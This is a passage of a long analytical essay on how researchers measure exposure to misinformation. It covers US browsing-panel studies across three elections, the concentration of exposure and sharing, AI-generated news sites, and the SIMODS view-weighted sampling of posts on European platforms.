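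The choice of domain list can more than double the result. *Selective Exposure to Misinformation*, a 2018 working paper by Guess, Nyhan and Reifler, covered the same people and weeks as their later paper but used a narrower list. A site qualified if it had published at least two articles that an earlier study coded as fake news, and if at least 80% of those articles favoured the same candidate. This left out older, more established sites with a poor record, such as Breitbart. By this definition, 27.4% of Americans had visited a fake news site, and such sites made up 2.6% of the news articles people read. The later paper used 490 sites. Journalists and fact-checkers had already identified 382 of them as notable publishers of falsehoods, and human raters had judged the other 108 to be negligent, deceptive or careless of the truth. With this list, the proportion of Americans who had visited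 such a site rose to 44.3%, and the sites' share of articles read rose to 5.9%. Facebook's apparent role also changed, since people had been on Facebook shortly before 22.1% of visits to sites on the narrow list and 15.1% of visits to those on the broad one.

Researchers rate the sites without reading the individual articles. Guess and colleagues compared their list with professional fact-checks and found that more than 93% of the checked articles from listed sites were false. That probably exaggerates how false the sites are, because fact-checkers choose articles that already look wrong. In the same paper, only 111 respondents, about 4% of the sample, read an article on an untrustworthy site that fact-checkers had found to be false or misleading. So the share of people who read a false article on one of these sites is somewhere between 4% and 44%, and the browsing log doesn't have enough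 information to narrow that range.

Lists also miss false articles on reputable sites, which could account for many visits because those sites get most of the traffic. For example, half of the pages people open on listed sites might be false, along with 3% of those they open on other news sites. With 5.9% of visits going to listed sites, false pages there would make up about 2.95% of all news visits, and false pages elsewhere about 2.8%. The list would catch only the first group. A 3% error rate is plausible, since Russell and colleagues found an incorrect claim in 5% of the human-written newspaper articles they checked. Many such errors are trivial compared with the fabrications that get a site listed, so missing them matters less to a researcher who cares about serious falsehoods.

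Researchers then weight the panel to resemble the population. In the 2020 study, only 97 of the 1,151 participants, or 8%, were under 30, although that group makes up about a fifth of US adults. Each of them would have to count roughly two and a half times to make up the difference, and the estimate for young adults would still depend on what 97 people did. Weights can correct only for measured traits. If the suspicion that draws some people to conspiracy sites also makes them refuse tracking software, adjusting for age or education won't correct for their absence. Somewhat reassuringly, Guess and colleagues found that their panel's attitudes to privacy resembled the public's.

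Finally, researchers can link each log to the same person's survey answers, which they can't do with website traffic totals. In *Untrustworthy Website Exposure and Election Beliefs*, Dahlke and Hancock (2025) combined 21 million visits by 1,194 Americans with surveys in two waves around the 2020 election. Visitors to untrustworthy sites were 17.3% more likely than others to believe that the certified winner had not won. Many of them were probably inclined to believe it anyway, so the researchers used a machine-learning method that adjusts for how likely each person was to visit such sites. The association shrank to 4.2%. It was 12.6% for conservatives, whose candidate had lost, and about zero for liberals. Among conservatives, each additional visit was associated with an increase of 0.035%, or about 1% for nearly 30 more visits. Dahlke and Hancock tested whether unmeasured differences could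 explain the pattern and thought it unlikely, but the study can't prove that the visits changed people's beliefs.

### Three elections on the same panel

*Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election* (Moore, Dahlke and Hancock, 2023) repeated the 2016 design with a longer list of 1,796 domains: the original 490, another 66 from academic research and 1,240 that NewsGuard rated as repeatedly publishing false content. It covered 7.5 million visits by 1,151 adults and found that 26.2% of Americans had visited a listed site, a smaller share than in 2016. Those who had done so made 22.8 visits on average, down from 32.1, and spent 38.6 seconds on each, down from 64.2. Multiplying the share of adults who visited a listed site by their average number of visits gives about 14 visits per adult in 2016 and 6 in 2020.

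The 2024 study *Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* covers 6 million visits by 1,069 adults. Its researchers preregistered the work, committing to a plan in advance. The abstract describes a further decline, and the percentages come from a talk that Ross Dahlke gave in Cape Town in June 2026. According to media scholar Axel Bruns's notes on the talk, *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* (Bruns, 2026), about 16% of people visited an untrustworthy site in 2024.

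Most people surveyed expected the opposite. In April 2025, Verasight told 1,000 US adults that 26.2% of Americans had visited an untrustworthy site around the 2020 election and asked how 2024 compared. According to *A slim majority think more Americans visited untrustworthy sites*, 56% thought the share had risen, 36% thought it had stayed the same and 8% thought it had fallen.

| | 2016 | 2020 | 2024 |
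|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Guess and colleagues | Moore and colleagues | Bruns, on Dahlke's talk |
| Adults logged | 2,525 | 1,151 | 1,069 |
| Window | 7 October to 14 November | 2 October to 9 November | Four weeks before the election and one after |
| Devices | Laptops and desktops | Computers, phones and tablets | Computers and phones |
| Domain list | 490 sites | 1,796 sites | An academic list and NewsGuard's |
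| Visited at least one listed site | 44.3% | 26.2% | About 16% |
| Visits that came by way of Facebook | 15.1% | 5.6% | 3% |

The three are only partly comparable. The 2016 and 2020 windows both cover 32 days before the election and six after it. The lists of sites differ, but the 2020 list is longer and should capture more visits, which makes the fall from 2016 to 2020 more convincing. However, misinformation sites often disappear quickly, and a list drawn up from the scandals of one election will suit that election best. NewsGuard partly fixes this by updating its ratings every week. One team found that fewer Americans visited fake news sites in 2018 than in 2016, while another found consumption generally stable over the same period. Moore and colleagues think that different lists may explain part of the disagreement.

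Phones are a bigger problem. The 2016 figure of 44.3% covers only computers, whereas the 2020 figure of 26.2% from Moore and colleagues also covers phones and tablets, for which 30% of their participants had data. Measured separately, exposure in 2020 was 34.2% on computers and 13% on phones and tablets. The computer figure can exceed the combined one only if it leaves out people without computer data. Evidently some participants supplied only phone or tablet data, which lowered the combined figure. It is therefore probably better to compare 44.3% with 34.2%. Exposure still fell, since the confidence intervals don't overlap (40.8% to 47.7% in 2016 and 29.4% to 39.1% in 2020), but by about ten points rather than eighteen.

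The same effect may explain some of the later fall to 16%. At the two rates from 2020, raising the share of panel members who supply only phone data from 30% to 60% would lower combined reach from 28% to 21%, even if nobody changed their habits. Bruns gives a single figure for all devices in 2024, so the size of this effect is unknown. If the weights add as much noise as they did in 2020, the margin of sampling error for 2024 is about three points either way, too small to explain a ten-point fall.

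It is also uncertain how much people visited these sites. According to the abstract of the paper on 2024, fewer people visited untrustworthy sites, but those who did visited more often. In 2020, adults averaged about six visits each. With reach at 16% in 2024, each visitor would have had to average about 37 visits to match the 2020 average per adult, compared with 22.8 per visitor in 2020. If visitors averaged more than 37, Americans as a whole would have opened more untrustworthy pages in 2024 than in 2020, despite the fall in reach. Reach doesn't show how unevenly visits are spread across the population, so that has to be measured separately.

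Moore and colleagues tested two explanations for the decline up to 2020 and rejected both. Visits to mainstream news sites were about the same in both years, so people hadn't given up on online news. They hadn't turned to fact-checkers either, since the share of Americans who visited a fact-checking site fell from 25.3% to 13.1%. The timing of the recording may explain part of the decline. It stopped on 9 November 2020, two days after news organisations declared Joe Biden the winner, so it missed most of the false claims of election fraud that followed.

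The researchers attribute a visit to a platform if it was among the last three sites the person opened in the 30 seconds beforehand. By this measure, Facebook's share of visits to untrustworthy sites fell from 15.1% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2020. Dahlke put it at 3% in 2024, when X had become a more important source. The decline could mean that Facebook's labels and rules were working. The researchers also considered whether people were still seeing the same stories on Facebook without clicking on them. In that case, people might see as many false headlines as before, even though the log recorded fewer visits from Facebook.

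### Visits to AI-generated sites

The 2024 researchers also matched the logs against a separate list of untrustworthy AI-generated sites. This is the closest the series has come to testing the fear that AI would flood an election with fake news sites. These sites reached more people in 2024 than in 2020 but accounted for a small fraction of all exposure to untrustworthy sites, and no demographic group stood out as especially exposed. Neither the abstract nor Bruns's notes include percentages for these findings. Bruns says the 16% and the other headline figures exclude the AI-generated sites.

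The useful finding is the small share in 2024. The rise since 2020 is less informative, because hardly anyone could have run an AI-written news site in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. Operators sometimes buy lapsed addresses and fill them with AI text, so if the 2020 logs contain a visit to an address on the AI list, the person almost certainly saw an earlier, human-written site there.

The lack of demographic differences is also weak evidence, because probably very few people in the sample visited AI-generated sites. If 2% did, that would be about 21 people. With so few, even a large difference between age groups or parties could easily look like chance.

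Lists of AI-generated sites also go out of date quickly. NewsGuard's count more than doubled in the year to October 2024, according to S&P Global (2024). *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, lists a later NewsGuard count of 2,089 in its references. Some of the added sites will have been new, and others may have been running unnoticed during the election. NewsGuard's analysts first found such sites by searching the web for common chatbot phrases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, but a careful operator could delete those phrases.

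Even so, the missing sites probably don't change the conclusion. If the list contained only half of the AI-generated sites active in November 2024, and the missing half were as popular as the rest, the true share of visits would be double the measured share, which would usually still be small. The sites that analysts find through search engines are also likely to be the ones that readers find. The list could miss most of the sites without changing the conclusion, as long as it included the ones that get most of the traffic.

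Better detection could make visits to AI-generated sites appear to have grown more than they have. In 2026 NewsGuard launched a continuously updated feed of AI content farms with the detection company Pangram. If researchers use this feed for the next election and compare the result with 2024, they will find more AI-generated sites partly because detection has improved. They could avoid this by also checking the 2024 browsing logs against the new list, though sites that had changed hands since then would still distort the comparison.

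The larger gap is AI text on sites that are not on the AI list. An established conspiracy site that began using a chatbot to write its articles would count as an ordinary untrustworthy site, and a careless local newspaper that did the same would not count at all. The 2024 result therefore covers only mostly automated sites that pose as news outlets. It does not measure how much of the false text people read on other sites came from a model.

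### The same visits as a share of different totals

The same browsing can seem common when measured by reach and rare when measured as a share of web visits. Moore and colleagues estimate that their 26.2% corresponds to nearly 68 million Americans, who made 1.5 billion visits to untrustworthy sites around the 2020 election. But their participants made about 6,500 web visits each, of which an average of six, or roughly 0.1%, went to listed sites.

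The 5.9% for 2016 is much higher because it is a share of news only. Budak and colleagues cite a study of Twitter with a similar result, in which untrustworthy sources made up 6.7% of the political links that users saw during the 2016 campaign. People see links in a feed that they never open, but the two figures are close, which suggests that the links people saw on Twitter in 2016 were not far worse than the news they visited.

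Budak and colleagues report that untrustworthy websites received between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic on average in the US, the UK, France and Germany from 2017 to 2021. The study behind this range probably used NewsGuard's ratings of 3,592 domains. Budak and colleagues attribute these ratings to the 2016 browsing study, which used the 490-site list, so they seem to have mixed up the two studies. If the total included only traffic to the rated sites, which are mostly news outlets, the range is more comparable to the 5.9% than to the 0.1% of all visits in 2020. All four countries have strong mainstream media, and the range doesn't cover places where untrustworthy sites might be more popular.

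The smallest figure, 0.1% of the American media diet, comes from *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen and colleagues, 2020), which added television. Its total includes entertainment as well as news, which is one reason the percentage is so small. The numerator counts only fake news websites, while the denominator includes television, so a false claim on a cable news programme counts towards the total but not as misinformation. Guess and colleagues mention cable news and talk radio among the sources that future studies should cover. The 0.1% is a good estimate of the share of media time Americans spend on fake news websites, but it underestimates by an unknown amount how much of what they watch and read is false.

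These denominators come from a small circle of researchers. Two of Budak's four co-authors on the review also worked on the television study, and a third, Brendan Nyhan, co-wrote the 2016 browsing study. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and a different team produced the 2020 result, but the most cited figures are only partly independent of each other.

### What a browser log leaves out

A log contains addresses, and many people now get their news in places where the address doesn't change. When someone scrolls through Facebook in a browser, the address remains facebook.com however many posts go by. Moore and colleagues could therefore see a false story only if the person clicked on a link and left the site. Similarly, the log records a visit to a chatbot but not what the chatbot told the person.

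The software works inside the browser, so it records nothing people see in phone apps. This probably explains much of the difference between the 34.2% of people exposed on computers and the 13% on phones and tablets. Phone users don't necessarily see less misinformation, since most reading and watching on a phone takes place in apps. Moore and colleagues suggest that some exposure may have moved to text messages, WhatsApp and TikTok between 2016 and 2020, and they note that nearly twice as many Americans often get news on a smartphone as on a computer. They found that visits to mainstream news sites held steady, which is evidence against a general move away from the browser, but false content could still have moved to apps faster than reliable news did.

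One remedy is to record the screen. Moore and colleagues point to Screenomics, a method in which software takes screenshots as volunteers use their devices. The screenshots include apps and notifications, and researchers have already used them to study exposure to political information. However, someone then has to work out what each screenshot shows and whether the content is false, which is far slower than matching addresses to a list. Volunteers must also agree to share images of nearly everything they do on their phones.

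The newest logs in the series end shortly after the November 2024 election, before the AI video generators of 2025 and 2026 let anyone make a realistic clip with sound from a sentence of text. Repeating the study now with the same software would still miss most of these videos, because people watch them mainly in feeds and apps, where a browsing panel can record at most that someone opened the site.

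## Measuring how unevenly exposure is spread

Around the 2020 election, American adults made an average of about six visits to untrustworthy websites, but roughly three-quarters made none. Researchers have found similarly uneven exposure on Twitter, on the web and in health information.

Suppose 1,000 people make 100,000 visits to news sites, and 1,500 of those visits go to untrustworthy ones. The prevalence is 1.5%, and the average is 1.5 untrustworthy visits per person. If the 100 people who visited untrustworthy sites most made 77% of those 1,500 visits, they made about 11.6 each. The other 900 people made only 345 between them, or about 0.4 each, so at least 555 people made none. The median, the number of visits made by the person in the middle of the ranking, is therefore zero, and the average of 1.5 doesn't describe a typical person.

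A researcher can describe this group properly by reporting four numbers besides the average: the share of people who made any visit (here at most 44.5%), the median, and the shares of all visits made by the top 1% and the top 10%. The first number rises by the same amount whether a person clicks once by accident or a hundred times on purpose. Because fewer than half the people made any visit, the median stays at zero however much the heaviest visitors read. The top 10% share can also hide extremes. If the top ten people made 37% of the visits, they averaged about 56 each, while the other 90 people in the top 10% averaged fewer than seven.

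The top shares also have a weakness, because rare events look concentrated by chance. If each of 1,000 people opened one untrustworthy page a year, on a random day, about three of them would do so on a typical day. Those three would account for all of that day's visits, even though everyone behaves identically over the year. Researchers can guard against this by recording for longer, or by calculating the same shares for something else the same people saw, for comparison.

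### Twitter, the web and health information

In the best-known measurement of concentration, 1% of a sample of voters on Twitter, now X, accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched voter registration records to Twitter accounts and studied 16,442 of them from August to early December 2016. They sampled posts by the accounts each person followed and kept the political ones that linked to a page outside Twitter. Links to 300 fake news sources made up 5.0% of the total. Budak and colleagues give 6.7% as the share users saw, but that is the share of political links that the voters posted themselves.

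With the most extreme accounts set aside, fake news sources supplied an average of 1.18% of the political links in a voter's feed, well below the pooled figure of 5.0%. The pooled figure is higher because of people with very large feeds. The 1% of users with the most political links received 12% of all such links but 74% of those to fake news sources, so about 31% of the political links in their feeds were to such sources. For everyone else, the pooled figure was about 1.5%.

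But Grinberg and colleagues counted posts by followed accounts as exposures, whether or not the person ever scrolled to them. Among the heaviest consumers of fake news, the median user had almost 4,700 political links a day in their feed, more than anyone could read. If people saw 5% of the posts available to them, the average voter outside the extreme group would have seen about ten links to fake news sources in the last month of the campaign. Heavy users probably saw a smaller fraction than that, so the 80% figure is probably too high. In the extreme case where everyone saw the same number of political links, the 1% with the fullest feeds would account for about a fifth of the fake news people saw, instead of 74%. That would still be about 20 times their share of the population.

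The 2016 figures for Russian accounts also describe potential exposure. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) linked the feeds of 1,496 Americans to their survey answers. In the last month of the campaign, people had an average of about four posts a day from Russian accounts in their feeds, but the median was zero. The averages were 106 for national news organisations and 35 for politicians.

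Eady and colleagues also found that the top 1% received 24% of exposures to posts from news organisations and 37% of those to posts from politicians, so Twitter users' exposure to political content was very uneven even without the Russian accounts. Exposure to the Russian posts was more concentrated, with the top 1% receiving 70%, but 1% of this sample is only 15 people. On average, each of them accounted for almost 5% of all exposures to the Russian posts, so a different sample could easily have produced a noticeably different figure.

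A much larger sample gives similar results for websites. Zhou, Yang and González-Bailón, in *The Puzzle of Misinformation*, used browsing records that the measurement company Nielsen collected from about 140,000 Americans during 2018. About 79% of them never visited any site rated unreliable. One percent, or some 1,400 people, made 65.3% of the visits to unreliable pages, while 1% made 43.2% of the visits to reliable news pages. Some of that gap may come from the chance effect described above, since visits to unreliable pages were rarer.

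In a 2026 *Nature Aging* study, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues examined whether exposure to dubious health information follows the same pattern. According to the University of Utah's *Online exposure to medical misinformation concentrated among older adults*, they recorded about 9 million page addresses over four weeks, including 500,000 YouTube videos, and rated the health sites for credibility. *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited*, a summary of the paper, describes a sample of 1,059 US adults in late 2023. Only 13% of participants visited any of the 78 low-credibility sites. Those sites received about 3% of visits to health sites, and low-credibility videos received about 10% of health views on YouTube.

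Participants made an average of 0.5 visits to low-credibility sites, and one made 122. Without survey weights, the total was about 530 visits, so that participant accounted for nearly a quarter of them.

The top 1% accounted for 37% of exposure and the top 10% for 77%. The university describes the 77% as a share of visits to websites, but this doesn't fit with the other figures. If 13% of people visited a low-credibility site and the top 1% made 37% of the visits, the remaining 12% made 63%. The next 9% of people, who are the most frequent visitors in that 12%, must have made at least three-quarters of the 63%, or 47%, so the top 10% would have made at least 84%. The 77% probably covers websites and YouTube together, as the summary implies, although survey weights could also explain the mismatch.

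| Source | What the researchers counted | Top 1% | Top 10% | Top 1% for ordinary content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grinberg and colleagues | Links to fake news sources in Twitter feeds, 2016 | 80% | Not given | 12% of all political links |
| Eady and colleagues | Posts from Russian accounts in Twitter feeds, 2016 | 70% | 98% | 24% for news organisations, 37% for politicians |
| Zhou and colleagues | Visits to unreliable web pages, 2018 | 65% | Not given | 43% for reliable news pages |
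| Lyons and colleagues | Low-credibility health content, 2023 | 37% | 77% | Not given |

People aged 60 and over were substantially more likely than those aged 18 to 29 to encounter low-credibility health content on websites, even after the researchers accounted for how much they browsed. On YouTube, older adults saw about as much of this content as younger adults, but they watched fewer health videos, so it made up a larger share. People who already believed false claims about health were also more likely to see such content. Because the surveys took place midway through the recording, this could mean that believers look for the content, that the content produces the beliefs, or both.

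### The people who spread it

Sharing is even more concentrated than exposure. In Grinberg and colleagues' sample, 0.1% of the voters posted 80% of the links to fake news sources. That was about 16 people, too few to say much about who they were. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) therefore studied a larger sample, 664,391 registered voters, during the 2020 campaign. In that sample, 2,107 "supersharers", or 0.3% of the voters, posted 80% of the links to fake news sources.

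Supersharers were 58 years old on average. Of them, 59% were women and 64% were registered Republicans. Grinberg and colleagues had suspected that many heavy sharers in 2016 used software to post for them, but the larger study found little sign of this. No more than about 7% of the supersharers appeared to be bots, and about three-quarters of the average supersharer's posts were retweets, apparently made by hand. AI would have added little to this activity, because retweeting takes almost no effort.

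Only 5.2% of the voters followed a supersharer, and supersharers supplied 24.4% of the fake news available to their average follower. The rest of the sample received nothing directly from them, so this 0.3% of people probably accounted directly for less than a quarter of everyone's potential exposure, not 80%. The estimate leaves out the wider audience that supersharers' posts may have reached when other users passed them on.

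### Demand and recommendation

One explanation for the concentration is that a minority of people want this material and look for it. The other is that recommendation software keeps showing it to certain people.

The health study supports the demand explanation. People mostly reached low-credibility health sites from other such sites or by going to them directly, rather than through Google or Facebook. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues' data also support it. On average, fake news sources supplied 4.11% of the political news available to a supersharer's follower, compared with 1.66% for the whole sample. Without the news that supersharers posted, the followers' figure would still be about 3.1%, so these followers had also chosen to follow other accounts that posted fake news.

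Zhou and colleagues found that people opened more unreliable pages the more news they read from reliable sources and the more politically varied that news was. The pattern held for both liberals and conservatives. When a person's reading became more varied from one month to the next, that person also tended to visit more unreliable pages. These findings mostly contradict the idea, which the demand explanation can suggest, that people who visit unreliable pages read only conspiracy sites.

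Zhou and colleagues call these readers "better informed", meaning that they read more news, and more varied news, but the study did not test what they knew. Part of the association is mechanical, since anyone who opens more pages has more chances to land on a bad one. But volume alone did not explain the pattern on Twitter, where Grinberg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the political links in someone's feed was associated with a doubling of the proportion from fake news sources, and therefore with 20 times as many links from those sources.

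Experiments also suggest that recommendation software matters less than many people think. In the most thorough one Budak and colleagues know of, researchers gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a reverse-chronological feed for three months. The usual algorithmic feed showed people more content from politically like-minded sources than the chronological feed did, but less from untrustworthy ones. On YouTube, bots that started from real people's viewing histories and then followed the site's recommendations saw less partisan content than those people did. After the far-right network Parler went offline in January 2021, overall consumption of fringe content did not measurably fall, because consumption moved to similar sites.

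Browsing panels mostly capture what people chose to look at, and the Twitter studies counted posts from accounts people followed but not posts the platform recommended from strangers. These gaps matter for AI content, and they bias both methods toward the demand explanation. Even within followed accounts, much of the exposure was accidental. Eady and colleagues found that most Russian posts reached people through retweets by ordinary users they followed, and that retweets accounted for 75–80% of exposures by election day.

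Recommended posts from strangers may have become more important since then. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit in which other researchers ran 120 automated accounts on X during the 2024 US campaign. Right-leaning accounts gained the most visibility among users who did not follow them. The audit concerned political leaning, not accuracy, but it suggests that the platform could show people content they had not asked for.

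### Whether AI content follows the same pattern

The best direct evidence on AI content is the 2024 browsing panel, in which older adults and Republicans were still more likely than others to visit ordinary untrustworthy sites, but no group stood out for visits to AI-generated ones. The small number of visitors could explain this. People may also have reached the AI-generated sites by accident, perhaps while searching for an everyday topic, in which case age and party would matter little. Or a few people with no obvious trait in common may have made most of the visits. To tell the last two explanations apart, researchers would need the median number of visits, the share made by the heaviest visitors and the routes by which people arrived, but the study's abstract gives none of these for AI-generated sites.

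Cheap production alone won't get AI content to people who aren't looking for it. Visokay and colleagues found most of the growth in AI text on poorly linked websites, which few people are likely to stumble on. AI content will reach everyone else only if platforms show people posts from accounts they don't follow, and if it interests people who don't care about politics. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that memes and videos may attract such people, which could weaken or even reverse the pattern they found for news sites.

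Short-video feeds meet the first condition. For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new TikTok account and classed 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as "AI slop", its term for low-quality AI-generated video. The same test on YouTube Shorts found 104 (21%). The new accounts had no history, so the results can't reflect their owners' tastes. They might reflect other users' tastes, since TikTok starts newcomers on popular videos. Each test used one account, an established user who skips such videos may see fewer of them, and the videos classed as slop aren't necessarily false.

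AI's main advantage in these feeds may be that it allows more attempts. Someone who makes three videos a week by hand posts about 150 a year, while an account that posts 50 AI videos a day posts more than 18,000. If one video in 1,000 takes off, the person can expect 0.15 hits a year and the AI account 18. This assumes that AI videos are just as likely to succeed and that the platform doesn't limit accounts that post so often. Accounts that mass-produce AI content do exist. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) examined 153 of them, alongside TikTok and Instagram search results in Spain, Germany and Poland.

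Average exposure would be a poor way to detect AI misinformation reaching people who weren't looking for it. The table adds 1,000 exposures to false AI videos to the earlier example of 1,000 people with 1,500 exposures. It compares what happens if everyone sees one of the videos with what happens if the 100 most exposed people account for all the added exposures.

| | Before AI videos | One video each | All to the top 10% |
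|---|---|---|---|
| Average exposures per person | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Median | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Share of people with any exposure | At most 44.5% | 100% | At most 44.5% |
| Top 10%'s share of exposures | 77% | 50% | 86% |

Average exposure can rise by the same amount whether AI content is reaching new people or mostly adding to the exposure of people who already saw a lot. A rising median and a falling top share would indicate that it was reaching new people, while a rising top share would indicate that it was mostly reaching the already heavily exposed. Budak and colleagues want platforms to publish exposure figures for the most exposed users, where they think the risk of harm is greatest, but the median and reach would be just as important for detecting a wider spread.

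The available platform figures are mostly totals. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports about 34 million views of misinformation with AI-generated images or video in its sample. That total could come from 34 million people who saw one post each or 340,000 people who saw 100 each.

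## Sampling posts in proportion to their views

The 34 million views come from SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically), a European project that estimates how much misinformation people see inside platforms, where browsing panels record very little. Science Feedback, a non-profit whose network of scientists reviews public claims, leads the project with fact-checking organisations from Spain, Slovakia and Poland, the monitoring group Check First and the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya. The project covered Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, in spring 2025 and again that October. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, published in March 2026, adds a count of AI-generated material.

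### From search terms to rated posts

Ideally, each platform would draw a random sample of everything its users saw. None did, so the researchers built a substitute.

The researchers chose about 100 search terms per language on five topics: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. They collected 3.3 million posts, with about 18 billion views, from these searches and from a set of posts that LinkedIn supplied directly. Many posts were off topic. For example, someone might mention Covid-19 only to say when a story took place. The researchers therefore took 20,000 posts at random per platform and language and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini model to discard those unrelated to public affairs.

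They drew a view-weighted sample of 500 of the remaining posts for each platform and country. The weighting matters a lot because most posts have few viewers. The average TikTok video had about 23,000 views in the full collection and about 300,000 in the sample.

Professional fact-checkers then sorted the sampled posts into categories. They classed a post as misinformation if it stated or clearly implied a verifiably false or misleading claim that might cause public harm. "Credible" posts gave accurate information on important matters, and "unverifiable" ones were mostly opinion. "Borderline" posts supported a misleading narrative without stating an outright falsehood, and "abusive" ones contained hate speech, insults or spam. The fact-checkers set aside posts that were irrelevant, deleted or in another language. A second fact-checker independently rated a fifth of the sample and gave the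 same rating 85% of the time.

The project's formula for prevalence uses three of these categories:

prevalence = misinformation posts / (misinformation posts + credible posts + unverifiable posts) × 100

The denominator excludes irrelevant, borderline and abusive posts. It follows the advice of experts who commented on the EU's plans for such indicators and wanted misinformation compared with other content on similar topics rather than with everything on the platform.

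### Results by platform

In October 2025, misinformation made up 25% of the rated posts (those in the formula's three categories) on TikTok and 1% on LinkedIn. The table also gives the spring 2025 results from Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*. The last column is the product of the two columns before it.

| Platform | Misinformation, spring 2025 | Misinformation, October 2025 (95% interval) | Share of that misinformation with AI images or video | AI misinformation as a share of rated posts |
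|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20% | 25% (22.6–27.5%) | 24% | 6.0% |
| Facebook | 13% | 15% (13.2–16.8%) | 7% | 1.0% |
| YouTube | 8.5% | 12% (10.6–13.9%) | 19% | 2.3% |
| X | 11% | 11% (9.0–12.2%) | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 8% | 8% (6.5–9.2%) | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 2% | 1% (0.5–1.5%) | 0% | 0% |

Health accounted for 57% of the AI-generated misinformation on TikTok and 61% on YouTube. It was also the largest topic in misinformation overall, at 43%, and the most common false narrative was that diet or folk remedies can treat major diseases. In one YouTube video, an AI-generated "Dr. Isabela Navarro", with a white coat and fake diplomas, claimed that honey raises testosterone in humans. The video had 61,700 views and no AI label. Its channel posted only videos of this fictitious doctor and was earning money from YouTube. Viewers in this sample were more likely to see an invented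 doctor than election misinformation or deepfakes of politicians, which have been the focus of public warnings.

Only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation had a visible AI label, from either the platform or the person who posted it. Science Feedback gives labelling rates of 14% on TikTok, 1.8% on Facebook, 0.9% on YouTube and zero elsewhere. These are probably shares of all the AI-generated misinformation in the sample, since they add up to about 16.5%. They can't be rates for each platform, because the overall rate would then be at most 14%.

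The same percentages indicate roughly how many posts the AI results rest on. They fit a total of 109 posts, 18 of them labelled: 15 on TikTok, two on Facebook and one on YouTube. TikTok probably supplied about 60 of the 109, in which case about a quarter of those 60 were labelled. TikTok's 24% would then represent about 60 posts out of 250, and sampling error alone could move it by about five points in either direction. The AI shares for X and Instagram must rest on a handful of posts each.

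The sampled posts had 1.9 billion views altogether, so the 34 million views of AI-generated misinformation were 1.8% of the total. On TikTok, AI-generated misinformation received about 23 million of 604 million views, or 3.9%. This is lower than the 6.0% in the table partly because the 604 million includes views of borderline and abusive posts.

### Why the browsing panels found so much less

In the browsing panels, untrustworthy sites received about 0.1% of all web visits in 2020 and 5.9% of news visits in 2016. The SIMODS percentages are much higher than 0.1% mainly because they are shares of a much narrower set of content. The researchers selected topics on which misinformation is common, then removed posts unrelated to public affairs, such as cooking, football and dance videos.

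The results are much closer when the percentages are shares of similar kinds of content. The 5.9% of news visits is not far below the 8% to 15% of rated posts on Instagram, X, YouTube and Facebook. In the American health study, low-credibility videos received about 10% of health views on YouTube, close to the 12% for YouTube in Europe. The definitions differ, but these figures don't suggest that either method is badly wrong.

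To estimate AI misinformation as a share of everything people watch on TikTok, one more factor is necessary:

share of all views = (share of views on the five topics) × (prevalence) × (AI share of misinformation)

SIMODS measured the second and third factors. Their product is 25% × 24%, or 6% of rated posts. Science Feedback gives no figure for the first, so any value is an assumption. AI misinformation on the five topics would receive 0.3% of all TikTok views if those topics account for 5% of viewing, and 1.2% if they account for 20%.

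These small percentages can still add up to regular exposure. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites research in which the median user watched about 90 videos a day. At 0.3%, someone who watches that many would see one misleading AI video about every four days, and at 1.2% about one a day. If exposure on TikTok is as concentrated as it was on Twitter and the web, most people would see fewer and a minority far more.

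Changing the denominator doesn't remove the whole gap. Under the same two assumptions, misinformation of all kinds would receive between 1.25% and 5% of TikTok views, which is still 12 to 50 times the 0.1% of web visits. Some of the remaining difference is real, since TikTok had the highest prevalence of the six platforms, while the same calculation for LinkedIn gives 0.05% to 0.2%. Some comes from what each method counts as false, since the SIMODS fact-checkers judged individual posts and included claims such as "Lemon detoxifies the body". A feed also plays the next video without anyone clicking on it.

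### How much the search terms matter

Half of the search terms were neutral, such as "migrants" or "Zelensky". The other half were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". The fact-checkers dropped any term in the second half if its first 20 results contained no viral misinformation. The list therefore favours terms that lead to viral misinformation, which probably makes the estimates too high.

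Science Feedback argues that weighting by views reduces distortions from the platforms' search functions. This is true for posts that the search found, but a post that matched no search term can't be selected, however many people saw it. Suppose posts found with neutral terms have 100 million views, 5% of them on misinformation, and posts found with loaded terms have 50 million, 40% of them on misinformation. Misinformation then gets 25 million of the 150 million views, or 17%. If the search missed another 350 million views of ordinary posts on the same topics, 5% of them on misinformation, the true figure is 8.5%. The search will also have missed some false posts that use slang or coded spellings, which lowers the estimate.

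LinkedIn is the exception because it gave the researchers a random set of posts, so they did not need search terms. It had the lowest prevalence, at 1%, compared with 25% on TikTok. LinkedIn might well contain little misinformation anyway because it is a professional network, but the researchers collected posts differently on the two platforms.

*Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media* (Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from within the project, uses the spring 2025 data to test how sensitive the results are to the list of terms. The researchers drew terms at random from the list, allowing repeats, so some terms appeared two or three times and others dropped out. They then resampled the posts those terms had found, recalculated the prevalence, and repeated the whole process thousands of times.

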